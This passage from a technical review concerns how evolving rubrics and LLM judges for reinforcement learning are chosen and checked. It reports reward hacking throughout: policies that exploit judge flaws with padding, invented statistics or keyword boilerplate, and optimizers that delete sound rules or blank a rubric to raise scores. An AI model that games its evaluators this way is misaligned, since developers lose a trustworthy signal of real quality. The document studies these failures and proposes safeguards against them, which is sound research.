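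RLER gets some information about direction, because GPT-4.1 decides whether a feature counts for or against a report and can consult sources from several searches to do so. But the final ranking of criteria depends only on how much the reports' scores vary on each one. If GPT-4.1 mistakes a harmless feature for a strength, and half of the reports have that feature, the mistaken criterion ranks near the top. The rule can also delete a sound criterion that every report currently meets, and the policy can then violate it without penalty unless GPT-4.1 writes it again. The permanent criteria limit this risk.

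The trained model's average score on four benchmarks for long answers rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. Adding the evolving criteria to the permanent ones raised the average by up to 2 points, and the gain grew as training continued. In a separate test with fixed rubrics, criteria based on search results led to an average of 56.7 after 500 steps, compared with 55.6 for criteria written without a search and 54.8 for one general rubric.

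These benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so they provide some evidence of whether training moved the model in the right direction. But like the training reward, they may give too much credit for adding material, a weakness Mahmoud and colleagues found in rubrics. Shao and colleagues also observed that a higher training reward did not always mean a higher benchmark score. They did not compare ranking criteria by spread with any other way of choosing them, so the gain may have come from the new criteria despite the ranking rule.

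### Training a rubric writer on pairs that the old rubric ordered

RACE, the system that Chen and colleagues built, trains the rubric writer itself. A single 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answers questions and, under a different prompt, writes a rubric for each question. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model applies the rubrics. Training alternates between the two roles, and the scores determine when to switch:

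- **From answering to rubric writing.** RACE counts a group of answers as saturated if its average score is high and the standard deviation is at most 0.06. It switches when a running average of the saturated share reaches 40%.
- **From rubric writing to answering.** RACE compares the rubric writer's average reward over the last five steps with the average over the five before. It switches back when the gain is 0.005 or less.

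RACE adjusts the 40% and 0.005 thresholds as it goes, aiming for about 25 steps of answering and 12 of rubric writing.

While training the policy, RACE also collects material for the rubric writer. When a group's scores barely differ, it checks whether the answers themselves differ in wording or meaning. If they don't, it discards the group. If they do, it attributes the tie to the rubric and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. The rubric writer later proposes eight new rubrics for the same question, and each earns

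reward = (new score of the stored winner − new score of the stored loser) / max(old margin, 0.05)

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the old rubric gave the two answers 0.82 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives them 0.84 and 0.81 earns 0.6, and one that gives them 0.85 and 0.60 earns the maximum of 1. A new rubric that gives them 0.60 and 0.85 earns −1, even if the second answer really is the better one.

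The old rubric thus determines which answer in the pair is ranked higher, although RACE stored the pair because that rubric barely separated the answers in the group. How often this ranking is right depends on how well the old scores track quality within such a group. If scores and quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the highest-scoring of eight answers is better than the lowest-scoring one about 73% of the time, compared with 27% if the correlation is −0.3.

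Random mistakes in the order tend to cancel out over many pairs, but systematic ones do not. If the old rubric slightly favored long answers, the longer answer will usually be the stored winner. The rubric writer will then get more reward for criteria that strongly favor length, so training can turn a slight bias into a large one.

Chen and colleagues tested the resulting rubrics on two benchmarks where the better answer is known, but did not measure how often the stored order was right. The comparison system, EvoLM, switches roles on a fixed schedule.

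| Benchmark and judge | EvoLM | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, training judge | 46.0 | 49.2 |
| RewardBench 2, GPT-5.4 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| JudgeBench, training judge | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 |

If the stored order had been mostly wrong, the rubrics would probably have done worse on these benchmarks than EvoLM's. But the result is only an average over fixed sets of answers. The score on RewardBench 2's safety questions fell from 43.5 to 41.6, and a bias that matters only for the policy's own answers might not show up in the benchmark results.

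The policy trained with RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. About a third of that gain came from one benchmark, and two other settings of RACE's targets averaged only 71.4. RACE also did not restore the spread of scores, as the average standard deviation fell from 0.073 to 0.064. The share of tied groups stayed between 22% and 29%, whereas under the fixed schedule it reached 44% in a sample of 100 prompts late in training.

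### Ordering pairs by how the answers were made

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) avoids the circularity by ranking answers without using the judge's scores. It trains three models in repeated rounds: a challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a reward model judges the answers. The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver scores poorly. J-Zero uses the spread of the solver's scores only to choose tasks, keeping those where the spread is widest.

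The judge learns from two kinds of pairs in equal numbers:

- **Solver against challenger.** Both models answer the same task, and the system labels the solver's answer as better because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- **Divided against direct.** The challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The system labels the combined answer as better than the solver's direct answer to the whole task.

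These labels rest on assumptions, which Chu and colleagues checked by having an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers without seeing the labels. Claude's choices matched 87.9% of the solver-against-challenger labels at first, but only about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both models. They matched only 21.1% of the divided-against-direct labels in the first round and fewer than half until the fourth, but 70% to 80% later. Across both kinds of label, Claude's choices matched only about 55% of the judge's training labels in the first round, slightly better than chance.

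The judge still improved over ten rounds, with its accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rising from 92.6% to 93.9%. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and fell by 0.7 points on the easy pairs, in which the better answer does. The judge had become less dependent on elaborate style, which a policy can easily learn to produce.

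Freezing the judge made little difference to the solver for three rounds. After that, the solver trained under the frozen judge stopped improving and finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop each method, so the final scores probably have some selection bias. The judge also started out as a strong reward model, so the experiment shows that a good judge can adapt without losing accuracy, but not that a poor one can become good this way.

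### Replaying candidate rewards on the same answers

EvoRS tests a change before using it for training. Its reward system can combine continuous scores, checklists and penalties, and every five training steps GPT-5.4 can propose changes to any of them. GPT-5.4 first reads recent answers and their scores to find out what is going wrong, then designs several candidate reward systems. EvoRS runs the current system and all the candidates on the same answers, normally from 12 prompts that include low-scoring, high-scoring, high-variance and random groups. A candidate stays in the running only if it meets these conditions:

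- It works on every answer.
- It does not lower any of six diagnostic measures by 0.05 or more. These include bias, hacking risk and the ability to separate answers.
- It does not lower the average of the diagnostic measures by more than 0.15.
- Its scores have a standard deviation of at least 0.02 and a range of at least 0.05.

Every candidate's scores must have a minimum spread. From the remaining candidates, EvoRS selects the one that best corrects the problem GPT-5.4 identified without changing the scores of sound answers much. When the problem is that the scores barely separate the answers, a spread above the minimum can also count in a candidate's favor. EvoRS keeps the current system if no candidate improves on it.

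In one writing run, GPT-5.4 found that the rubric gave the answers nearly the same scores and did not catch template-like text. The selected change tightened three of the six criteria to penalize unfilled placeholders and unsupported details, among other faults. It raised the standard deviation only slightly, from 0.067 to 0.073.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the scores ranked answers in the right order during training. In a blind audit of 480 groups of answers, they compared the order implied by each method's reward with independent preference rankings. EvoRS kept the share of tied groups low and, at most checkpoints, agreed with the independent rankings more closely than the other methods did. This agreement is better evidence than a wide spread of scores alone, which an arbitrary criterion can also produce.

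### A comparison of hacking rates

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on writing and roleplay using five reward methods. They measured the hacking rate, which is the share of written answers, or of a roleplay character's turns, that match predefined patterns such as invented statistics or padding with generic drama. Three language models rated quality.

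| Method | Hacking, writing | Hacking, roleplay | Score variance, roleplay | Quality, roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.7% | 6.06% | – | 60.9 |
| RLAIF (one fixed rubric per task) | 13.8% | 7.43% | 0.0029 | 59.9 |
| RaR (a fixed rubric for each prompt) | 14.7% | 8.52% | 0.0061 | 60.0 |
| RLER | 11.0% | 9.58% | 0.0137 | 59.6 |
| OpenRS (new criteria for each pair of answers) | 10.1% | 8.83% | – | 58.6 |
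| EvoRS | 6.5% | 5.25% | 0.0063 | 65.7 |

Across these methods, spread was a poor guide to quality. In roleplay, RLER appears to have had the widest spread, but it also had the highest hacking rate and ended below the untrained model in quality. RaR and EvoRS had almost the same spread but very different hacking rates and quality. In writing, EvoRS had both the widest reported spread and the least hacking.

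This single comparison does not test the causal effect of spread. The methods differ in many ways, and all four alternatives to EvoRS ended below the untrained model in roleplay. EvoRS used GPT-5.4, while RLER's criteria came from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. This version of RLER also used only the policy's answers, without the search results that had helped in research tasks.

The hacking audit may favor EvoRS too. For writing tasks, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 advice that lists fabricated authority, self-certification and the coupling of quality dimensions as forms of hacking. These closely match the audit's three categories. Li and colleagues state that GPT-5.4 never saw those categories, and it may have discovered the patterns in the answers, but the overlap still makes the audit less independent. A recheck with three language models and some human labels supported the ranking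 of EvoRS, the untrained model and RaR in roleplay, but it did not include RLER.

Simple text statistics are consistent with the audit. In roleplay, 23.1% of sentences were repeats under RLER, compared with 7.0% for the untrained model and 1.1% under EvoRS. EvoRS also had a clear quality advantage over RaR in roleplay, where it did better in 145 of 194 matched conversations. Its advantage in writing was small, with better results than RaR on 502 prompts and worse results on 463.

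Li and colleagues then removed parts of EvoRS one at a time:

| Version | Quality, roleplay | Hacking, roleplay | Hacking, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.7 | 5.25% | 6.5% |
| Can change only the criteria | 61.2 | 6.54% | 6.0% |
| Uses the final reward system from the start | 60.6 | 7.17% | 5.4% |
| Does not compare candidates | 62.5 | 6.85% | 10.8% |
| Cannot reject every candidate | 63.9 | 7.99% | 5.4% |
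| Keeps no record of earlier changes | 62.4 | 6.20% | 8.5% |

Every removal lowered roleplay quality, which supports both comparing candidates and having the option to reject them all. The hacking rates are less consistent, since the version that could not reject all the candidates had the highest rate in roleplay but one of the two lowest in writing. Writing quality differed by at most 0.7 points.

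Using the final reward system from the start produced the lowest roleplay quality of any version, possibly because the later changes to that system targeted faults the policy had developed under earlier versions, and a policy trained under the final system from the start developed different faults. If so, a reward system that passes a test late in training may still be wrong for an earlier policy.

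### When the measure of direction is wrong

Comparing results with an outside reference helps only if the reference is sound and the comparison tests the right thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several failures in software agents for contract review and code assessment. These agents improved by rewriting prompts, without reinforcement learning, but much like the training systems, they kept a revision when its score went up.

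In one case, a language-model judge compared an agent's explanations with reference explanations. The judge gave weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer responded to this by changing the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The reference explanations came from human reviewers, but the judge measured how similar the wording was rather than whether the explanations agreed about the defect.

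Another system rewrote the instructions for a judge that rated code, to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The judge matched the reference exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning (given as 10 elsewhere in the paper), but on only 51.9% of all 54 directories. If its ratings of the original 15 stayed the same, it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The labels may explain part of this gap, because experts scored the first 15 directories and a model tuned to their scores labeled the rest. Still, one would expect a fall this large from tuning repeatedly on so few examples.

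A third case shows why scores need spread as well as the right direction. The optimizer replaced the code judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning usable ratings, so the surrounding software filled in 3 out of 5 for every answer. Because the human ratings clustered near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the empty rubric. EvoRS's minimum spread would have ruled it out as a training reward because it gave every answer the same score.

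Wrong labels can do more damage when an optimizer learns from them than when they are used only for evaluation. In one contract-review system, an import error had marked some faulty clauses as acceptable. When the agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Wahi points out that the error would have produced one wrong number in a single evaluation, but the optimizer turned it into a lasting loss of ability.

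### What separates the successes from the failures

The systems differ most in how they determine which answers are better and how they check this.

| System | What determines which answers are better | What spread is used for | Outside check on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLER in DR Tulu | A language model that reads the answers and sources | Ranking the criteria | Benchmarks for the final policy |
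| RACE | The old rubric's scores | Deciding when to rewrite and which pairs to store | Labeled benchmarks for the finished rubrics |
| J-Zero | How the system produced each answer | Choosing tasks | An outside model for the training pairs, and a labeled benchmark in every round |
| EvoRS | A language model's diagnosis, tested by replay | A minimum requirement, and sometimes the problem to correct | Independent rankings during training |

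J-Zero and EvoRS have the best evidence that their rewards continued to favor better answers as training went on, and both checked this separately from the spread of the rewards. Neither system used human labels to decide which changes to keep, but both used some evidence from outside the current judge when deciding whether to replace it. The systems whose failures Wahi reports also had outside references, but those references were too few, partly wrong, or easy to match without doing the task better.

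DR Tulu is a partial exception to this pattern, because it improved substantially while ranking its criteria by the spread of their scores alone. It based its criteria on retrieved sources and also used a set of permanent criteria. These two features may have meant that most criteria already rewarded better responses before the ranking began. RLER's poor roleplay result is consistent with this explanation, since that version had no search results, but its weaker criteria-writing model could also explain it.

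A direct test would change only RLER's rule for ranking criteria. One run would keep the criteria with the widest spread in scores. Another would require a minimum spread, then keep the criteria that agree best with independent rankings of a small sample of the policy's current answers. If both runs produced equally good policies, the language model that writes the criteria would already be providing enough information about which answers are better, and the extra rankings would be unnecessary.

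## Safeguards and how well they have been tested

A team that lets training results influence its choice of judge faces four sources of error: random mistakes in the judge's verdicts, scores inflated by flaws that a policy can exploit, leakage from reused labels, and changes in the judge. Most safeguards address only one of these, and researchers have tested most safeguards on problems other than choosing a judge.

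### Correcting rewards for random mistakes

If a team knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for models that operate desktop software. Their judge looks at the final screenshot and decides whether the model completed the task. The corrected reward is

corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (a − f)

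where the verdict is 1 or 0, a is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts, and f is its false-positive rate. If a is 0.9 and f is 0.2, an accepted attempt earns 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. Successful attempts then earn 1 on average and failed ones 0, as they would under a perfect judge.

Sumyk and Kosovan set aside 840 tasks per operating system and labeled the outcomes to estimate the error rates. The average success rate on three benchmarks was 23.3% before training, 30.8% after training on raw verdicts and 35.9% after training on corrected verdicts.

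This gain is hard to explain. Each of these models trained on one operating system, so the correction shifted and stretched all of a model's rewards in the same way. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change has no effect on this kind of training in expectation. When a single model trained on all three systems, the correction could change the balance between them, but the gain over raw verdicts was only 1.6 points. The larger gain may come from a change in the size of the updates. It may also be chance, since the results have no error bars.

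GRPO cancels the correction completely, because it subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. A correction therefore has to come after that step or account for it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adjusts for the effect of errors on both the reward and the standard deviation, and reports accuracy gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

All these corrections assume that errors don't depend on the answer's content. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the wrong labels followed the model's mistakes, and one of the corrections failed even when given the true error rates. They found no test of these corrections against false positives that a policy can exploit.

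Exploitable errors are different. The lax judge described earlier accepts every right answer and always the same 40% of wrong ones. The formula gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected answers −0.67, so accepted wrong answers still earn as much as right ones.

Correcting the scores doesn't make them safe for comparing judges either. The same formula estimates accuracy from a judge's acceptance rate. Before training, it gives the correct figure of 10% for the lax judge. After one unit of training time, the lax judge accepts 70% of answers and the formula gives 50%, but true accuracy is 15%. The estimate is too high because the policy now gives the accepted wrong answers more often, which has raised the judge's false-positive rate from 40% to 64%. Under the strict judge, the estimate is 24%, close to the true 22%. A team that compared corrected scores would therefore still choose the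 lax judge.

### Averaging several judges

Averaging reduces the errors that differ between judges but not the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze J judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

A group of J judges with correlation ρ between them is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ) independent judges. In one audit of real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/ρ, or about 1.8, independent judges.

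Choosing from more answers can quickly cancel the benefit of adding judges. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the score overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2 × v × ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the judges' average error. This limit assumes that very large errors are rare and leaves out any constant offset in the scores. Going from one judge to four that are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges lowers the limit by 18%, but raising K from 16 to 64 cancels that reduction.

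The judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If all the judges overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores look the same as they would if long answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, using 32 answers per problem from a very weak model. The answer with the highest average score across the judges was right on 10.0% of 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than with a single judge on average. At least one of the 32 answers was right on 36.7% of the problems. No weighting of the judges was clearly better than the plain average.

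These results concern picking among finished answers, and the theory does not cover a policy that changes in response to the judges. A small training pilot tested a different idea, using the judges' disagreement to select training data, and was inconclusive. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee based on labeled pairs of answers, but with 80 pairs it was too loose to be informative. A useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

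The team with four judges could average all four scores instead of choosing one judge. It would have to pay for all four throughout the long run, and the policy could still exploit any flaw they share.

### Finding a judge's flaws before training

Developers can also search for answers that a judge wrongly accepts and train the judge to reject them. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, this reduced the number of false acceptances during GRPO, averaged over ten runs, from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. But a new search found other worthless strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

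The exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues helps decide which flaw to repair first, because it also counts how often the policy writes each kind of answer. The audit needs 471 test problems for each kind of answer and 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of the number of answers in one training run.

The audit's predictions become less useful as the policy changes. In the main runs, exploitation never started with a flaw whose exposure was below 1.92. In the three follow-up runs where a second flaw replaced the first, the second flaw's exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46, so an audit with a cutoff of 1.92 would have missed it. A team can repeat the audit during training, but only for the kinds of answers it has thought to include. Blocking a flaw may not help for long either. In two runs, the researchers blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited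 first, and exploitation of another flaw began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

Testing the policy on new prompts with the same judge does not reveal flaws in the judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) relies mainly on this check and finds that the judge's score rises on held-out examples as well as on training examples. This is evidence that the policy did not just memorize the training prompts, but exploiting the judge would also raise both scores. The paper acknowledges that it does not compare the judge's scores with human ratings or with scores from other judges.

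### Revealing only which change won

Gold labels can expose inflation, but a system that consults them repeatedly may overfit to them. Thresholdout limits this by adding noise to numerical results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves. REUSE withholds the numerical results and reveals only which proposed change it accepted, if any.

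In each round, REUSE compares up to K candidates with the current version on the same labeled tasks. For each candidate, it counts only the tasks where exactly one of the two succeeds. A candidate that is no better than the current version should win at most half of these on average, so REUSE calculates the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well. For a candidate that wins 40 out of 60, this probability is about 0.7%.

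How small this probability has to be depends on how many comparisons could have taken place. Suppose REUSE has accepted p changes before round t. The number of possible histories is C(t − 1, p) × K^p, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p of the earlier rounds. REUSE gives each possible comparison an error budget of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

where α is the permitted chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. The budgets of all possible comparisons add up to at most α. Part of each budget pays for the test, and the rest pays for a lower limit on the size of the improvement.

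The gain a candidate needs depends on the logarithm of the budget, so it grows slowly even as the budget shrinks quickly. Suppose a team tests ten candidates per round on 10,000 questions with α at 5%, and exactly one of the two versions is right on 10% of the questions. In round 1, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about 1.2 percentage points. In round 20, after three acceptances, the budget is two billion times smaller, but the smallest detectable gain has only doubled, to 2.4 points.

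Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that predict the type of forest on a piece of land. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. The table shows the results with 2,000 reused labels. The researchers measured true improvement on 50,000 other examples.

| Rule for accepting changes | True improvement, in points | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
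|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the reused labels | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| A separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| An error budget split evenly over all comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The even split probably did poorly because it gives the first rounds, when large improvements are still available, no more budget than the last ones. REUSE avoided false acceptances but did not produce better programs than taking the highest score, so false acceptances did little lasting damage in this task. A falsely accepted judge could do more damage, because it would shape everything the policy learns afterward.

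A team could apply REUSE to judges by treating the policy from each trial run as a candidate and counting its correct answers on the labeled questions. The guarantee would cover that policy, but not the results of further training with the same judge. Nobody could look at which questions the policy got wrong, although that is a natural way to improve a rubric.

Testing ten policies on 10,000 questions also takes 100,000 grades per round. If the team first uses separate development labels to choose one policy, the number falls to 10,000, and the smallest detectable gain in round 20 falls slightly, to 2.0 points.

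### Measuring evidence by betting

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that lets a system learn more from its validation results. TRUST measures evidence with e-values, which work like the winnings from a series of bets.

A betting game can test whether a new version of a system is better than the current one. The bettor starts with $1 and bets only on questions that exactly one version gets right. Before each question, the bettor stakes 20% of the current capital on the new version at even odds, so a win multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the new version is no better, the bettor cannot expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence, at the usual 5% level, that the new version is better.

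The bettor's capital is the e-value. If the new version wins 70% of these questions, the capital reaches $20 after about 50 of them. The 1-in-20 limit holds however often the bettor checks the total and whenever the betting stops. Conventional tests lack this guarantee, which is why repeated checking produced so many false positives in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues.

TRUST bets on one validation question at a time and accepts the new version as soon as the capital reaches a threshold. It scores each question from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the two versions did equally well. The bettor gains when the score is above this break-even point:

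break-even point = (1 − tolerance) / 2 + β × chance that an earlier use of the question influenced the system

TRUST approximates that chance by the probability that the next question has already appeared in validation. The tolerance is the performance loss the team will accept, set at 10 percentage points in the experiments. The term with β makes the bets less favorable on reused questions, because the system may have adapted to them. With β at 0.01, as in the main experiments, TRUST allows reused questions to inflate the new version's advantage by up to 2 points.

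That allowance may be too small. Adaptive reuse caused a 13-point error in the random-label experiment by Dwork and colleagues. Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate β from data, so their guarantee depends on an assumption that REUSE avoids by restricting feedback. TRUST's guarantee is also more permissive. REUSE limits the chance of any false acceptance, while TRUST limits the expected share of accepted changes whose loss reaches the tolerance. Gao and colleagues set this limit at 30%.

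TRUST was tested on three benchmarks with two language models, using 200 validation examples over 30 rounds. The table gives averages over the six settings.

| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Higher validation score | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| A separate betting test in each round | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

Two stricter methods, which limit the chance of any false acceptance over the whole run, accepted only three changes between them. The overlap correction also seemed to help. Without it, 23% of accepted changes in one setting brought no improvement, compared with 10% with β at 0.01 and 0% with β at 0.03. The main comparison had only five runs per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

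A team could use the same kind of bet to decide whether to switch judges, by comparing policies trained under the old and new judges. It could stop grading as soon as the evidence was strong enough, saving physicians' time. But with a tolerance of 10 points, the team could accept a judge that makes the policy clearly worse, and a narrower tolerance would require more labels. EvoRS also replays proposed changes on recent answers and can reject them all, but its fixed cutoffs do not limit how often it wrongly accepts one.

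### Telling a changed judge from a changed policy

A judge can change without anyone deciding to replace it, for example when a company updates the model behind an online service. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect this in systems that monitor AI products. Before monitoring begins, the team collects human-scored answers, called anchors. The current judge regularly rescores some of them. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

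Li measures this shift with the same kind of bet that TRUST uses. There are ten bets, one for each direction of each of the five quality scores, and the system raises an alarm when any of them turns $1 into $100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. A separate monitor tracks the quality of the product's new answers. When this monitor raises an alarm, the system attributes the problem to the judge if the anchors have already triggered an alarm or do so within a set number of further answers. Otherwise it attributes the problem to the product.

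In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one anchor re-scored for every five new answers, the system detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When the original judge was kept but given stricter instructions, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset, allowing 300 further answers for the anchor scores to reflect the change.

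On that dataset, a conventional test repeated after every anchor raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's full system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer.

In reinforcement learning, the anchors could be answers that people graded before training. If the training score rises while the anchors' scores stay the same, the policy probably caused the rise. The anchors can't show whether the policy has improved or found a flaw in the judge, because an unchanged judge gives them the same scores either way. To find out, the team has to grade some of the policy's current answers.

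If the team hosts its own judge and saves the exact model and prompt, silent updates aren't a problem. Anchors would be more useful in a system that rewrites its own rubric. They could show how much more lenient each new version is on the same answers.

### A protocol for the team with four judges

No published experiment has tested all these safeguards together for choosing a judge. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) comes closest to a complete procedure, though it validates one judge for safety training instead of choosing among several. It tests the judge on fixed examples, freezes the decision threshold, and then checks the judge in training runs. Whenever the judge is updated, the procedure repeats both kinds of test and sets a new threshold only if the old one no longer meets the original rule.

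A protocol for the team with four medical judges could combine the safeguards as follows:

| Step | Error it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the candidates, selection rule and trial length in advance | Selection bias | Well established in statistics, inferred for judges |
| Screen out judges above a false-positive limit on the starting policy's answers | Inflation | Audits predict the first exploited flaw, but the cutoff is inferred |
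| Choose by the gain on gold-labeled questions | Inflation | Tested for robot rewards, inferred for language-model judges |
| Limit the number of switches and reveal only the winner | Leakage | Tested on other self-improving systems, inferred for judges |
| Re-score anchors and label some current answers | Changes in the judge, and new exploits | Anchors tested in product monitoring, inferred for training |
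| Confirm the final policy with unused labels and a judge never used in selection | Remaining selection bias and inflation | Used in experiments on judges, but not tested as part of a selection protocol |

The team should record any departures from its plan. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of how policies exploit reward models, froze its plan and listed each later change. One change was to check the policy every 10 steps, because the policy in a pilot had moved far from its starting point before the first check.

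Suppose a judge can accept at most 20% of wrong answers to pass screening. About 80% of the starting policy's answers are wrong, so 375 labeled answers would include about 300 wrong ones. A judge that accepts 15% of those would pass, even after allowing for sampling error and for testing four judges at once. The earlier lax judge, which accepts 40%, would fail. The limit shouldn't be much stricter, because more lenient judging sometimes trained better policies in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

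A trial run has to be long enough for exploitation to appear. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared runs that used a judge's scores with runs that used correct labels. After 50 steps, both showed the same early pattern. By step 150, training with correct labels had raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, while training with the judge's scores had left it flat. If some questions have an answer key, the team can add a similar run with correct labels to see how much real improvement is possible in the time available.

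The team then grades every trial policy on the same 1,000 questions. It keeps a default judge, chosen in advance, unless another leads by a set margin, such as 3 points. If it plans to choose again later, it also limits the number of switches. For each choice, it either collects new labels or reuses the old ones and reveals only the winner. Reuse requires enough labels for the planned number of rounds.

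Finally, the team confirms the choice of judge by doing a new run with it and grading the result on 1,000 unused questions. An ordinary confidence interval is then valid without correcting for the earlier selection. The additional judge should come from a different model family and compare answers without using the training rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy could do well on a rubric while its answers got worse overall.

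### When gold labels are scarce

Teams use judges because gold labels are expensive, so a protocol that depends on gold labels may be least practical in the fields that most need judges. This is a minor problem in mathematics, where a team can grade any number of policies with an answer key, but a serious one in medicine. With one trial per judge and a single choice, the team needs 375 grades for screening, 5,000 for the starting model and four trial policies, and 2,000 to compare the starting and final models on new questions. At five minutes per grade, physicians would need more than 600 hours to do this.

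A judge can reduce the number of labels needed if the team uses it only to make the estimate more precise. Li's monitor relies on this idea, with an expensive judge in place of gold labels. The team scores many answers with the judge, labels a random sample of them, and calculates

estimated quality = judge's average score + average of (gold label − judge's score) in the sample

The second term removes the judge's bias on the current answers, even if the judge is lax. If half of the answers are good and the judge is wrong about 10% of all answers, equally often in each direction, this method needs about 60% fewer gold labels than using gold labels alone. The saving shrinks if the policy learns to exploit the judge, because the judge then disagrees with the gold labels more often.

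Replacing the gold labels with a stronger judge is riskier. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families as measures of quality. The judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a team could reach opposite conclusions about open-ended work depending on which judge it used.

A team with few labels can also choose between judges less often. If it can collect only 300 grades per policy, and exactly one of the two policies being compared is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of their difference is about 1.8 points. The team can then reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, which may not be precise enough to choose among reasonable judges. It would do better to screen the judges once, pick one before training, and save the remaining labels for checking the policy during and after the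 run.
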